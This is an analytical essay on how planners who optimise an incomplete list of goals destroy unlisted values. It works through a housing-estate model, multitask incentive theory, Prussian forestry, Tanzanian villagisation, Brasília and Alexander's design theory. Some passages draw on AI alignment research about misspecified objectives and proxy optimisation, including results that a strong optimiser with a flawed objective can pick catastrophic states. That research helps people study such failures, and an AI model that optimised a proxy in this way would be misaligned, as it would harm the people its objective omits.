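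He suggests two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, some hidden goal is above its floor in every feasible state that maximises true utility. Theorem 1 then implies that optimising the partial list never leads to the best state. Under Actual Balance, some hidden goal is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that goal at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the list then eventually leaves people worse off than if the planners had done nothing.

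The estate meets Minimal Balance, because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), but it does not meet Actual Balance as Neth words it. Abolishing street life and setting the other three goals at 5.77 gives a total of 17.32, which beats 16, and the same is true of abolishing relatives. The estate still ends up worse than it began, because it loses both. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for a loss but not necessary.

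Actual Balance is nevertheless the most useful of these conditions for arguing about a real plan. Critics have to name one unlisted thing that people have now and show that nothing the plan could deliver would make up for losing it altogether. They can do this without a complete theory of what people value, but it is still hard to show. People in Bethnal Green valued living near relatives highly, yet many seem to have been willing to give up a good deal of it for a home with its own front door.

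Neth also distinguishes two measures of the damage. The estate scores 5.86 below the best possible state (20 − 14.14) and 1.86 below the old neighbourhood (16 − 14.14). The larger figure is the most that discovering and pursuing the full list of goals could gain. Residents will complain about the smaller loss, since nobody has ever lived in the (5, 5, 5, 5) estate.

These results describe where the process ends but not how long it takes, and a real housing authority may run out of money or lose an election long before then. The harm can also come sooner than in the table, because the model doesn't require the authority to use up the slack first. If it clears the old streets before it has built anything, the estate goes straight from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (2, 2, 0, 0), with a total of 4.

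### The people who carry out the plan

This section has so far treated the housing authority as if it moved resources directly. In practice it works through builders, managers and clerks, who have limited time and know what their bosses check. Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act on one's behalf the principal-agent problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the case where agents have several tasks and the principal, such as an employer or a client, can measure only some of them.

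In an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that were tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, so they preferred a flat salary.

In the model, an agent divides attention between tasks. The burden on the agent depends on the total, so an extra hour on one task makes the next hour on any other task harder to give. The wage is αx + β, where x is measured performance, β is a fixed sum and α is the strength of the incentive. A higher α may make the agent work more, but it also draws attention away from whatever x does not measure.

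Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a contractor who remodels homes to show how far this can go. The client can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose that a job done with none of these is worth nothing to the client, and that the contractor likes working up to a point and will put in some hours without a bonus.

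If the client offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor does best to spend every hour on punctuality, and the job becomes worthless. Under a flat fee the contractor gains nothing by favouring either task, so is willing to divide the hours as the client asks. The best contract is therefore a flat fee (α = 0), even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure, and even if the contractor does not mind financial risk.

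Real contractors don't abandon all courtesy for a small bonus. The extreme result comes from assuming that an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other in the contractor's personal cost. A more general version of the model has two tasks, where task 1 is measurable and task 2 is not, and the best α is positive only if

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) > 0.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the principal of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises with effort on it. When the tasks compete for the agent's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks. It can even become negative, meaning the principal should penalise a desirable activity. When effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the principal should pay a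 larger bonus. For example, a school could safely reward arithmetic scores if good arithmetic lessons also made reasoning easier to teach.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite figures from fast food as evidence. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of the otherwise very similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. On the multitask theory, a manager on a large sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, because head office can hardly measure it. A franchisee would bear that loss personally and so can safely have strong incentives.

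This large difference fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and nobody tested it by changing managers' pay. Franchisees also differ from managers in other ways, such as having invested their own money, and the companies chose which restaurants to keep.

A comparison within a single industry gives somewhat better support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronic components firms, many of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor that a firm would use its own salespeople was the perceived difficulty of measuring an individual's sales. This supports the claim that measurement shapes how firms organise work, but it doesn't show that a bonus makes people neglect what it leaves out.

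If the theory is right, hidden goals can suffer even when the planners know about them. A housing director might care a great deal about street life and still judge estate managers by the number of flats they let and the rent they collect, because those figures are regularly reported. The managers will then concentrate on lettings and rent, since their promotion depends on them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, one remedy is to weaken the incentive, and another is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to a colleague. For example, the estate might pay its rent collector partly on results and its caretaker a fixed salary.

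The same pressure may arise without an employer. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose that it arises wherever a feedback mechanism in a complex system rewards an imperfect proxy. Their cases include evolutionary competition and distributed social systems as well as central government. If they are right, removing the planner does not necessarily remove the problem.

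### When leaving a goal out does little harm

The estate also shows when an incomplete list of goals does little harm. The authority adds 3.48 to the total by using spare resources, before it takes anything from anybody. A town with empty land and unemployed builders has plenty of spare resources, so planners there can probably rely on a crude list. In a crowded neighbourhood, people already use every square metre, so new building takes something from somebody.

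Some hidden goals improve along with the stated ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that every attribute uses up resources of its own. Suppose instead that the fourth goal were privacy, and that it always matched the condition of the flats without using extra resources. The estate would start at (2, 2, 6, 2) with a total of 12 and finish at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 7.07) with a total of 21.21. Relatives would still disappear from the neighbourhood, but residents would be much better off overall. However, goals that rise together at first may later stop doing so. For example, a family gains much more privacy from a first bathroom than from a third.

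How hard an authority optimises its plan matters as much as what the plan contains. Residents of the original estate are better off than in the old neighbourhood at every later stage until (7, 7, 1, 1), when the authority has reached 99 percent of its highest possible score. An authority that settled for 85 percent would stop at about (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), with a total of 19.48, and could do so without knowing what it had left out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar result for AI agents with flawed fixed objectives, where limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

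We can easily choose 85 percent here because we can see the whole table. A real authority would have to guess the figure, and its funders may ask why it left the last 15 percent undone.

Floors offer another kind of protection. If a law stopped C and D from falling below 3, the authority would finish at (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), with a total of 18.81. Any floor above 1 would leave residents better off than they were in the old neighbourhood. Some floors exist without any law, since a determined grandmother will take two buses. But a legal floor only protects things that somebody has thought to protect, which brings back the problem of the incomplete list. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people gain if the optimiser holds every unlisted goal fixed, or, under some further assumptions, if the designer keeps revising the list.)

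### Would a longer list help?

On the estate, a longer list of goals gives a better result. An authority that names only the condition of the flats ends at (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total of 10. Naming two goals raises the total to 14.14, and naming three raises it to 17.32, which is already better than the old neighbourhood. Naming all four with equal weight gives the maximum of 20. The long checklists and blunt warnings that helped students recall their goals therefore look like an easy improvement for planners too.

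Under Theorem 1, a single missing goal still falls to its floor, so a long list of goals does not prevent serious harm if that floor is very low. Even a planner who names every goal can get the trade-offs between them wrong.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimiser whose objective rises with every attribute people care about but may trade one for another at the wrong rate. A state is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can raise one attribute from there without lowering another. The paper proves that, if the set of feasible states is bounded, then for every state on the frontier, some objective of this kind has its maximum there. So if any state on the frontier is terrible, optimising some complete list of goals with the wrong trade-offs leads to it.

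In one example, an automated system buys a restaurant's ingredients and prepares its meals. It has accurate figures for the number of meals served and for customer satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. For some such objectives, the best plan is still to make as many cheap meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

On the estate, the worst frontier states are those like (10, 0, 0, 0), with a total of 10. An authority could end up in one by maximising the score A + (B³ + C³ + D³) ÷ 1000. This score includes all four goals and rises with each, but modest amounts of B, C and D add so little that giving up any A to get them never raises it.

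That formula is peculiar, and Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that bad objectives exist, not how likely they are. Ordinary mistakes do less damage. If the authority adds up all four goals but counts A double, the estate ends at (7.56, 3.78, 3.78, 3.78), with a total of 18.90, which most residents would be happy with. The complete list does worse than a list that omits C and D only if the authority gives A more than about six and a half times its proper weight.

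But an error of that size is plausible in a government plan. A council may mention neighbourliness in the preamble to its housing strategy and then give it no budget, no staff and no place in anyone's annual review. In practice the council has left neighbourliness off its list of goals, and a researcher who counted the goals in the document would not notice the omission.

Scoring nearly all outcomes correctly doesn't fully protect against harm either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. The best outcome is for both to go straight on, a single turn by either train is somewhat worse, and if both turn they crash. An objective could match human values for three of these four outcomes and still rank the crash first, and a strong enough optimiser would choose the crash. Cross and colleagues also prove that, for continuous objectives, however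 strictly a designer limits the size and frequency of disagreements with human values, short of allowing none, some objective will stay within those limits and still give the worst possible state the highest score.

They build such an objective by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, which they admit is not very natural. For social planning, the worry is most realistic when a plan puts people in conditions that none of them has experienced. Residents may give sensible answers about every kind of street they know, but planners who fit a score to those answers cannot check its rating of a kind of street that nobody has lived on.

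Neth objects more broadly that the original model covers too few kinds of proxy. He calls an objective that omits some goals a subset proxy, and points out that planners also use other kinds. They may include every goal but combine them too simply, for instance by giving equal weight to two goals that deserve different weights. The work by Cross and colleagues partly covers that case. Planners may also optimise something that nobody values for its own sake, because it has usually accompanied something people do value. Soviet planners did this when they judged furniture factories by the materials used.

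Theorem 1 still holds after this change. Neth notes that its proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to rise with the attributes the proxy contains. If a factory's target is tonnes of timber, comfort falls to its minimum, like every other attribute the proxy omits.

Neth lists strategic behaviour among the things the model still lacks, which is probably the most serious gap for anyone applying it to a government. In the model, a higher score always means more of something real, even if people would have preferred something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing answers to the state's basic skills tests to geography students in order to get a better performance rating. Cheating like this could raise scores without improving either the students' basic skills or their creative thinking.

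## What happens when a society is redesigned in one step

The imaginary housing authority that traded street life for flats could have stopped at any stage. If a councillor had noticed emptier pavements when the authority was at 85 percent of its highest possible score, the council could have cancelled the rest of the plan. A one-step redesign replaces many linked arrangements at once, so there is no chance to stop partway. The old street is already gone when people start to miss it, and nobody can go back to see what people used to do there.

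A large change is also harder to learn from. Suppose a government changes ten linked arrangements in one year and the harvest then falls. Any of the ten changes could be the cause, and so could the weather. If the changes also affect one another, so that new markets do harm only where there are new roads, the cause could be any of 1,023 combinations (2¹⁰ − 1). If the government had changed one thing in one district, it would have one main possible cause to examine and could compare the district with a neighbouring one.

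### Popper on large experiments

Popper based much of his case against Utopian engineering on the difficulty of learning from large reforms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that only small social experiments give planners reliable feedback, because when a reform involves many institutions, it is too hard to untangle causes from effects.

Popper also predicted that when a large reform surprised its planners, they would improvise one repair after another, because they would have no tested knowledge to fall back on. He called this "unplanned planning". The Utopian engineer would end up working piecemeal anyway, but in a hurry and with the old arrangements gone.

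Many of the surprises come from what he called the human factor. People staff every institution and use it in ways no design fully controls. Planners who cannot make the new society fit its members are tempted to remould the members to fit the society, which takes far more power than building houses.

Popper expected large plans to need a dictator for other reasons too, which the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander sets out in *The Open Society as an Enemy* (2024). Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for many years. Those whose houses or jobs stand in the way will object, so planners need enough power to overrule them for generations. Londoners first proposed the ideas behind the Elizabeth Line, a single railway 42 kilometres long, in 1919. Parliament gave permission in 2008, and the line opened in 2022. A plan for a whole society would pass through several leaders, any of whom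 might decide that the previous leader's blueprint was wrong.

Power on this scale also cuts planners off from information. People who cannot safely complain about a lost market or shrine won't tell the planners that it mattered. A tyrant will therefore probably know less about hidden goals than a town council worried about complaints, even if both mean equally well.

### When problems come in bundles

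J. McKenzie Alexander accepts that nobody can rebuild a whole society successfully, but he finds a gap in Popper's reasoning. Popper wrote that we "cannot possess" the knowledge required for large-scale engineering because we have too little practical experience of it. A lack of experience shows only that we don't have the knowledge yet. If knowledge comes from experience, a government could try to gain that experience.

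On this view, a Utopian plan needs a leader who is kind and skilful enough to win people's consent, successors who keep to the same plan, and enough knowledge of what society wants now and will want later. Every society struggles to find good leaders, so Alexander thinks the knowledge requirement is the main objection. He agrees with Popper about it because the Soviet Union spent enormous effort trying to acquire this knowledge and failed. But Popper's problem also applies to this evidence, because Alexander also blames the political paranoia of Soviet leaders, and we cannot learn from one country's history how well its planners would have done under calmer leaders.

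He mainly disagrees about the alternative, which is to make one change at a time. Suppose a town's transport scores 10 out of 20. If the town only adds buses, the score drops to 8, because parking is free, people keep driving and the buses run empty at great expense. If it only charges for parking, the score drops to 7, because people have no other way to travel. If it does both, the score rises to 15. A reformer who tries one change at a time and keeps only the improvements will stay at 10.

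Alexander describes such cases with a picture that the biologist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932. Each possible set of policies is a point on a landscape, and its height is how well society does there. Someone who only walks uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, which may be far lower than the highest peak. Alexander therefore recommends "multifaceted social engineering", which means changing policy on a chosen group of entangled problems together, even if things get worse for a while. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the Attlee government's reforms in Britain after the Second World War.

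The argument counts against a strict reading of Popper, who wanted reformers to change one institution at a time, but it helps less with hidden goals. Planners judge the society they are aiming for only by what they have measured, so it may be worse than it looks. A government that expects things to get worse before they get better can also explain away any complaint, and a resident's report of a serious, unforeseen loss will sound like a complaint about the temporary decline.

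Attlee's best-known reform, the National Health Service, also kept more than it replaced. When it began in 1948, the state took over the hospitals and paid the bills, but patients mostly went to the same wards and family doctors as before. If the new system had disrupted a habit that patients valued, they would still have been there to say so.

### The forest that grew only wood

Scott's *Seeing Like a State* opens with the redesign of forests. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a wood shortage, which would cut the crown's revenue and might drive peasants to poach firewood. The foresters' stated goal was to deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood.

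Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees in a sample plot by sending assistants through it walking abreast, with boxes of nails in a different colour for each of five tree sizes. They marked each tree with the nail for its size, and the number of nails missing at the end gave the count. Mathematicians worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size would hold. Foresters then remade the forest to match these calculations, clearing the underbrush and planting large tracts with a single species, in straight rows, all at the same time.

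Peasants had used the old forest for much more than timber. They fed its leaves to their animals, used twigs for bedding them, made medicine from bark and roots, tapped sap for resin, and grazed livestock under the trees. None of this brought in revenue, so the tables left it out. The new forest ended most of these uses. People living nearby went on grazing and gathering where they could, and foresters treated this as a threat to their routine.

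The plan met its own goal for a long time, and the new forests reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply. Foresters had first planted Norway spruce to help exhausted woodland recover, but the first harvests were so profitable that few tried to bring back mixed forest. A spruce crop can take 80 years to mature, so a forester could spend a whole career on the first one.

According to Scott, problems appeared with the second crop. He quotes a forestry expert who says that growth fell by one or two quality classes within two or three generations of pure spruce, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. Scott argues that the first spruces had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest. Clearing dead wood and underbrush had removed the litter that fed this soil, along with many of the insects, birds and mammals that helped to build the soil. Foresters later put up nesting boxes, had schoolchildren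 tend ant colonies and reintroduced several species of spider.

Later evidence is less dramatic. A review for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reports that the first serious evidence of falling spruce yields appeared in Germany in the 1920s, but that later investigations have not confirmed an extensive problem. Growth rates in Europe now generally exceed those of 50 years earlier. Pure spruce could still be reducing yields, since nitrogen from air pollution might be feeding the trees, and the review notes that reliable data on successive crops are scarce. It also describes a significant decline in second crops of radiata pine in Australasia. Scott connects the story to *Waldsterben*, or forest death, but Germans mostly used that word in the 1980s for damage they blamed on air pollution.

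Some foresters in Germany warned of disease and exhausted soil as early as the 1880s. By the 1920s, others in Germany and Sweden were arguing that the rational choice was to plant mixtures of trees suited to each site.

The peasants' loss is better established than the collapse of the wood supply, and it has more to do with hidden goals. Everyone involved wanted wood, so if spruce ruined the soil, the foresters had made a mistake about means, and it eventually showed up in their own tables. The peasants' loss came at once, and the foresters' tables would never have recorded it.

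### Five million people on the move

In 1967 President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania began urging farmers who lived on scattered plots to form *ujamaa* (Swahili for "familyhood") villages. Few did, and in 1973 he made moving to villages compulsory. Over the next three years officials moved at least five million people, often with the help of the army or militia, who sometimes burned houses so that the owners could not return.

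The stated goals were good. The government could bring a school, a clinic and clean water to a village much more cheaply than to farms strung out across the hills, and it hoped that farmers working together would grow more. But a farmer's old farm had advantages that the plan left out. The house stood near the crops, so the family could chase off monkeys and wild pigs. The family knew which slope drained badly, and often kept several plots in different places so that one pest or dry spell would not ruin them all. Many people in the new villages had a long walk to their fields, while the land close to the houses wore out from overuse.

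Food production suffered, and Tanzania imported large amounts of grain in 1974 and 1975. Popper's warning about untangling causes applies almost exactly here. Drought struck in the same years, the price of oil had just soared, and the state paid farmers low fixed prices, which gave them little reason to sell. In 1976 the government also abolished the marketing cooperatives. Scholars have argued ever since about how much of the shortage to blame on the resettlement. The benefits are equally hard to attribute. Primary schooling expanded quickly in the 1970s, but the government was also running a national campaign for it and might have made progress without moving anybody.

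In his preface, Scott calls himself "an amateur as an Africanist" and says that the chapter owes a great deal to a Yale student's honours thesis, although several specialists read it and corrected him. There is little doubt about the campaign's scale or its use of force, but how much hunger it caused remains uncertain, partly because the government left too few districts alone to allow much comparison.

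### A capital without corners

Brasília is a different case because hardly anyone lived there before. Brazil inaugurated its new capital in 1960, on a plateau about 900 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The planner Lúcio Costa wanted traffic to flow without crossroads and civil servants of every rank to live in similar flats. He grouped the flats into superblocks with schools and shops close by.

The anthropologist James Holston, who lived in Brasília, found that residents missed street corners (*The Modernist City*, 1989). In other Brazilian towns, people strolled, met and gossiped on streets lined with shops, but Brasília had no crossroads and therefore no corners. Its planner, Lúcio Costa, had meant the shops to face the superblocks, away from the road. Shopkeepers moved their entrances to the road side, which created something like an ordinary shopping street.

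The planners had also made no lasting place for the construction workers, who were supposed to go home once the city was built. Many stayed and squatted on nearby land until the government gave them plots in satellite towns. The first, Taguatinga, was founded in 1958, two years before the capital opened. By 1980 about three-quarters of the federal district's population lived outside the planned city.

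Scott's chapter on Brasília agrees with Holston's book, but it is hardly independent evidence, since Scott says in his preface that he took "shameless advantage" of the book. In the city's favour, UNESCO put Brasília on the World Heritage List in 1987, and its federal district is among the richest and best-educated parts of Brazil, although that is to be expected where so many civil servants live. Migrants kept arriving because they found work there. The case is strong evidence that a skilled designer can leave out something that ordinary people notice within weeks, but it does little to show that they would have been better off had he never built the city.

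### What a tree leaves out

The street corner is easily lost in a redesign because it belongs to several things at once, including the shops, the pavement, the bus route and the evening stroll. In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander argued that planners almost always produce designs that rule out this kind of overlap. He listed nine examples, including Brasília, and called them all trees, after the mathematical structure.

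In a tree, any two units either have nothing in common or one lies wholly inside the other. Brasília's superblocks feed into side roads, which feed into a main artery for each half of the city, and the two halves meet at a central axis. Each superblock belongs to only one branch.

Alexander contrasts this with a corner in Berkeley, California, where a drugstore stood beside a traffic light. People waiting to cross read the headlines on a newspaper rack in the drugstore's entrance, and some bought a paper. The rack was therefore part of both the drugstore and the crossing. A planner drawing a tree would have to assign it to one or the other, and putting it inside the shop would unintentionally stop people from reading while they waited.

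He then counts how much a tree can hold. Take 20 elements, such as a rack, a light, a bench and so on, and let a unit be any group of two or more that work together. In a tree there can be at most 19 units. This is because each new unit has to join at least two separate pieces into one, and you can only do that 19 times before all 20 elements are in a single piece. If units may overlap, any combination of two or more elements can be a unit, which allows 2²⁰ − 21, or 1,048,555. (Alexander's name for a structure that allows overlap is a semilattice. It has one rule, that when two units overlap, the part they share must count as a unit too.)

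Those million combinations are an upper limit, and nearly all of them would be useless. Overlap matters only when it reflects how people use places, and Alexander himself says that a garbage can is full of overlap. His best evidence comes from Middlesbrough in England, which he says had 200,000 people. The sociologist Ruth Glass had recommended dividing the town into 29 neighbourhoods. For one of them, she then checked where the people who used the schools, youth clubs, post offices and grocers lived. Each drew people from a different area, and none of these areas matched the neighbourhood on her plan.

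Christopher Alexander thinks planners draw trees, meaning hierarchies whose groups never partly overlap, because they can't hold anything else in mind. If you try to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball, you can group them as fruits and balls or as small and large things, but you can't picture both groupings at once. If he is right, this helps explain why a design brief arranged under headings loses the things that belong under two of them.

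Alexander's mathematics is sounder than his history. Harary and Rockey (1976) replied that a city is neither a tree nor a semilattice, and doubted that any general structure of this kind could characterise one. Alexander also asserts, without measuring anything, that artificial cities have been "entirely unsuccessful" from a human point of view. He counts Manhattan among the natural cities that grew up more or less spontaneously, although state commissioners drew most of its street grid in 1811 and left landowners to decide what to put between the streets. Manhattan may well have all the overlap he admires, but if so, that overlap developed within a planned street grid.

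### Why the ward boss came back

Organisations can also look like trees on paper. Christopher Alexander cites the political scientist Edward Banfield, who studied how decisions were made in Chicago. On the mayor's chart, each official answered to one superior. In practice, influence shifted from week to week, depending on who cared about an issue and who could trade favours with whom. Reformers who relied on the chart would have misjudged what they were about to abolish.

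The political machine Merton described, which kept coming back after voters had thrown it out, also met needs that did not appear on any official chart. It quickly helped poor families by providing food, finding them a job, or speaking to the police when a son was in trouble. Merton quotes a Boston ward leader: "Help, you understand; none of your law and your justice, but help."

Other groups benefited besides poor families. Businesses got one person who could deal with a dozen quarrelling city departments. Ambitious immigrants got careers when respectable professions were closed to them, and gamblers and bootleggers got the kind of protection that the law gave other businesses.

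The later history of the political machines partly supports Merton's warning that they would return unless something replaced their help. Many of them weakened in the decades after the federal government began paying relief and pensions in the 1930s, as one would expect if families had turned to the boss because they had no better source of help. But Chicago's machine lasted into the 1970s, and in some cities the new federal jobs gave bosses more to hand out. The theory is also hard to refute, because a machine's return can be explained by saying that its functions were missing, and its absence by saying that something must have replaced them.

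A bigger problem is that some lost functions never return. No one rebuilt the casual trust that Jane Jacobs found lacking in the East Harlem projects. The ward boss came back because he earned votes by helping people, and Brasília's shopkeepers turned their shops round because they wanted customers. An East Harlem grocer might have wanted customers just as much, but the project had no shopfront to rent. A function probably comes back only if somebody gains by supplying it and the new design leaves that person room to do so. Merton's warning that abolition will fail is therefore too optimistic for many hidden goals, because abolition often works and the loss is permanent.

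### Roads and plots without houses

Scott chose cases of failure, as his subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, indicates, so they can show how large plans go wrong but not how often. In a passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reproduces, he criticises states that combine utopian plans with an authoritarian disregard for what their subjects want, and says that otherwise we have to weigh the benefits of state action against its drawbacks. He also thinks the worst disasters require a civil society too weak to resist, as Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) notes. Brasília fits these conditions loosely, since an elected president built it.

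One plan in Tanzania went well. While officials were moving farmers into villages, the government was also working with the World Bank on urban projects called Sites and Services. At the edges of seven cities, planners took mostly empty land, marked out formal plots and put in water mains and roads, most of them unpaved. People paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses. In the 1970s and 1980s the programme laid out 12 such neighbourhoods and put similar roads and pipes into 12 existing squatter settlements.

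Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2020), in *Planning Ahead for Better Neighborhoods*, studied how these places had turned out by the 2010s. They compared each new neighbourhood with land within 500 metres of its edge that had also been empty but filled up without the programme. They divided the land into blocks 50 metres square and looked for sudden changes at the boundary. Blocks on either side have similar ground and are about equally far from the city centre, so any such change probably comes from the project. They used satellite images for all seven cities and a survey of buildings for three.

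| Outcome | Planned plots compared with unplanned land nearby |
|---|---|
| Size of buildings on the ground, seven cities | About 12 percent larger |
| Size of buildings on the ground, three cities (sheds and garages excluded) | About 50 percent larger |
| Connection to electricity | 23 percentage points more likely |
| House value, estimated from the building's features | About 56 percent higher |
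| Quality of roof | Little or no difference |
| More than one storey, basic sanitation | Higher, but too imprecise to be sure |

The planned areas still had better access to roads and piped water three decades later. Michaels and colleagues estimate that in Dar es Salaam, the largest city, the project raised land values by at least 75 to 100 dollars per square metre of plot, at a cost of no more than 8 to 13 dollars.

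Some of the difference arose because the plots attracted wealthier people. To allow for this, the researchers looked at people who owned houses both inside and outside the planned areas. This reduced the advantage in quality by about a third, but the remaining effect was large. The researchers could not rule out that some of the investment would otherwise have gone to another part of the city.

The upgraded squatter settlements did much worse, although the programme spent about as much per square metre on them. Their housing was no better, and sometimes worse, than housing on nearby land or in old slums that the programme had left alone. Their roads and water supply were no better either, so those the programme provided had probably decayed. This comparison is weaker because people already lived in these settlements and the researchers could not find a good match for them.

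Michaels and colleagues explain the contrast with a model of owners' decisions. Someone with an empty plot on a good road has good reason to build well, but someone who already has a shack there must first pull it down, and will do so only if the road greatly improves the site. Many owners in the squatter settlements could not have afforded to rebuild anyway. The model also assumes that roads and pipes last only where enough owners build good houses. In Dar es Salaam, people had built on land meant for public use, and nobody maintained the roadside drains.

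This result challenges the view that Jacobs showed planners should always work with the existing neighbourhood. But the study measured buildings, roads, pipes and schooling. It did not measure whether people had relatives nearby or knew their shopkeeper, and the squatter settlements may have done very well in those respects.

Empty land helps explain the success, since the planners had few existing arrangements to destroy. It can't be the whole explanation, because Brasília was also built on nearly empty land. The two designs differ most in how much they settled in advance. Costa decided how people would live, down to which way the shops faced, while the Tanzanian planners decided where to put roads, pipes, plot boundaries and a few schools, clinics and markets.

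Residents find those things very hard to arrange for themselves. A straight road past 500 plots needs everyone's agreement, and once houses stand in the way, somebody has to lose one. An owner can decide alone what house to build and change it the next year. Someone who wants a room for a lodger, a shop at the front or a place for an elderly mother can build it without explaining why, so the planners didn't need to list those goals. The planners had also spent little, and residents could put their own money into whatever they cared about.

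Researchers could judge the programme because it covered only 24 areas and left the neighbouring land alone. Decades later, they could still see the difference at the boundary, a comparison that villagisation did not allow.

The poorest city dwellers could not afford a plot in the planned neighbourhoods, although about 45 percent of adults there had no more than primary schooling. Michaels and colleagues warn that if governments widely copied this scheme of plots and roads, many owners might be too poor to build well, and the roads could decay as they did in the squatter settlements. They suggest including some smaller and cheaper plots. A city could try that on its next site without demolishing anything on the last one.

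## How gradual cultural change comes to serve goals nobody listed

The owners of Tanzania's planned plots could add a shop or a lodger's room without explaining it to anyone. Customs can grow similarly, through small changes that people make for their own reasons over many generations. Some of these customs protect things that nobody listed as goals, and the people who follow them may not know what the customs are for.

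### How customs improve

Anthropologists call this process cultural evolution, and usually break it into variation, copying, selective retention and accumulation. For example, one archer ties the feathers onto an arrow a little differently from another, perhaps because the usual sinew has run out. Younger archers mostly copy whoever brings home the most meat, so better ways of tying feathers tend to last. The next small change starts from the improved arrow. After enough such changes, the arrow is better than any one archer could have made alone.

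The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example of what gradual cultural change can produce in *The Secret of Our Success*, which the Slate Star Codex essay *Book Review* quotes at length. The Fuegians of southern South America made an arrow in 14 steps, with seven tools and six materials. They preferred to make the shaft from a shrub with gnarled branches, although it needed a lot of straightening, and a right-handed archer used feathers from a bird's left wing.

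Gradual changes last only if people copy them accurately. If learners get each step of a 14-step procedure right 95 percent of the time, fewer than half learn the whole procedure (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49). At 99 percent accuracy, 87 percent do. Laboratory studies support this. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024), improvements are more likely to accumulate when people pass them on by teaching or language, and when groups are larger or partly connected to each other.

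Learners also copy things that don't matter. In Henrich's example, an admirer of a basketball star can't tell whether the star owes his success to practice, sleep, a prayer before the game or a taste for carrots, and may copy all of them. So the age of a custom doesn't show that every part of it does something useful.

### Fixing faults without a list

A year before he compared planned cities to trees, the architect Christopher Alexander explained how people can make good things without a full list of what they want. *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964) gives 21 requirements for a kettle, such as that it must not be hard to pick up when hot or tricky for children to hold. Alexander thought such a list could go on for ever. But people can notice a fault without a list. Those who live in a house soon find out that rain comes in, or that the eye-level grill spits fat at them.

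He argued that in cultures where people build their own homes, they fix such faults at once. An Inuit hunter who is too warm in an igloo cuts a hole in it, and plugs the hole with snow when the air gets cold. He can do this without a theory of ventilation. If a change makes things worse, he will notice that too and try something else. Tradition helps because these builders mostly do what their parents did and change only what is bothering them, so mending the roof does not cause problems in the rest of the house.

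Alexander imagined 100 lights, one for each requirement. A light is on when its requirement has a fault. Every second, each light that is on has a 50 percent chance of going off, because somebody is trying to fix the fault. A light that is off has a 50 percent chance of coming back on if any light connected to it is on, because one repair can cause another fault. For example, bigger windows brighten a room but reduce its privacy. Once all the lights are off, they stay off. How long it takes to reach that point depends on how the lights are connected.

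| Connections between the 100 lights | Average time until all are off |
|---|---|
| None | About 8 seconds |
| Ten separate groups of ten, with every light in a group connected to the others | About 50 minutes |
| Every light connected to every other | About 4 × 10²² years |

When every light is connected, all 100 must go off in the same second, and the chance of that is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. In a group of ten, the chance is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a group takes about 17 minutes on average and then stays off whatever the other groups do. The slowest of the ten takes about 50 minutes. (Alexander gave a quarter of an hour, which is the time for one group, and a little over two seconds for unconnected lights, which is close to the time for one light.)

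People who change a few connected things at a time can therefore reach a good arrangement even by guessing, while someone who changes everything at once needs to get every part right at the same time. Real designers do better than guessing. Alexander used the lights as an illustration and did not count the connections in any actual house. He also said that he had deliberately exaggerated the contrast between traditional and modern builders, and that traditional builders face simpler problems.

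One of Alexander's examples shows how fragile the process is. Slovak peasants were famous for their beautifully coloured shawls until the early twentieth century, when they got brighter, more varied aniline dyes and the shawls turned crude. Alexander thought the weavers had always been able to recognise a bad shawl and avoid repeating it, but had never needed to invent a good one, and the new dyes gave them too many choices at once.

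Alexander wanted modern designers to write down the possible faults in a design and then use a computer to sort them into nearly separate groups. His worked example, an Indian village, had 141 requirements. But a computer can sort only the faults that somebody has thought of, so his method gave up the advantage he admired in traditional designers. Philip Steadman, writing in Buildings and Cities, calls Alexander's book the most serious and sustained theoretical contribution to the "design methods" movement of its day. By 1971, as *notes on notes on the synthesis of form* recounts, Alexander had rejected design methods as a subject of study and thought it absurd to separate the study of designing from its practice.

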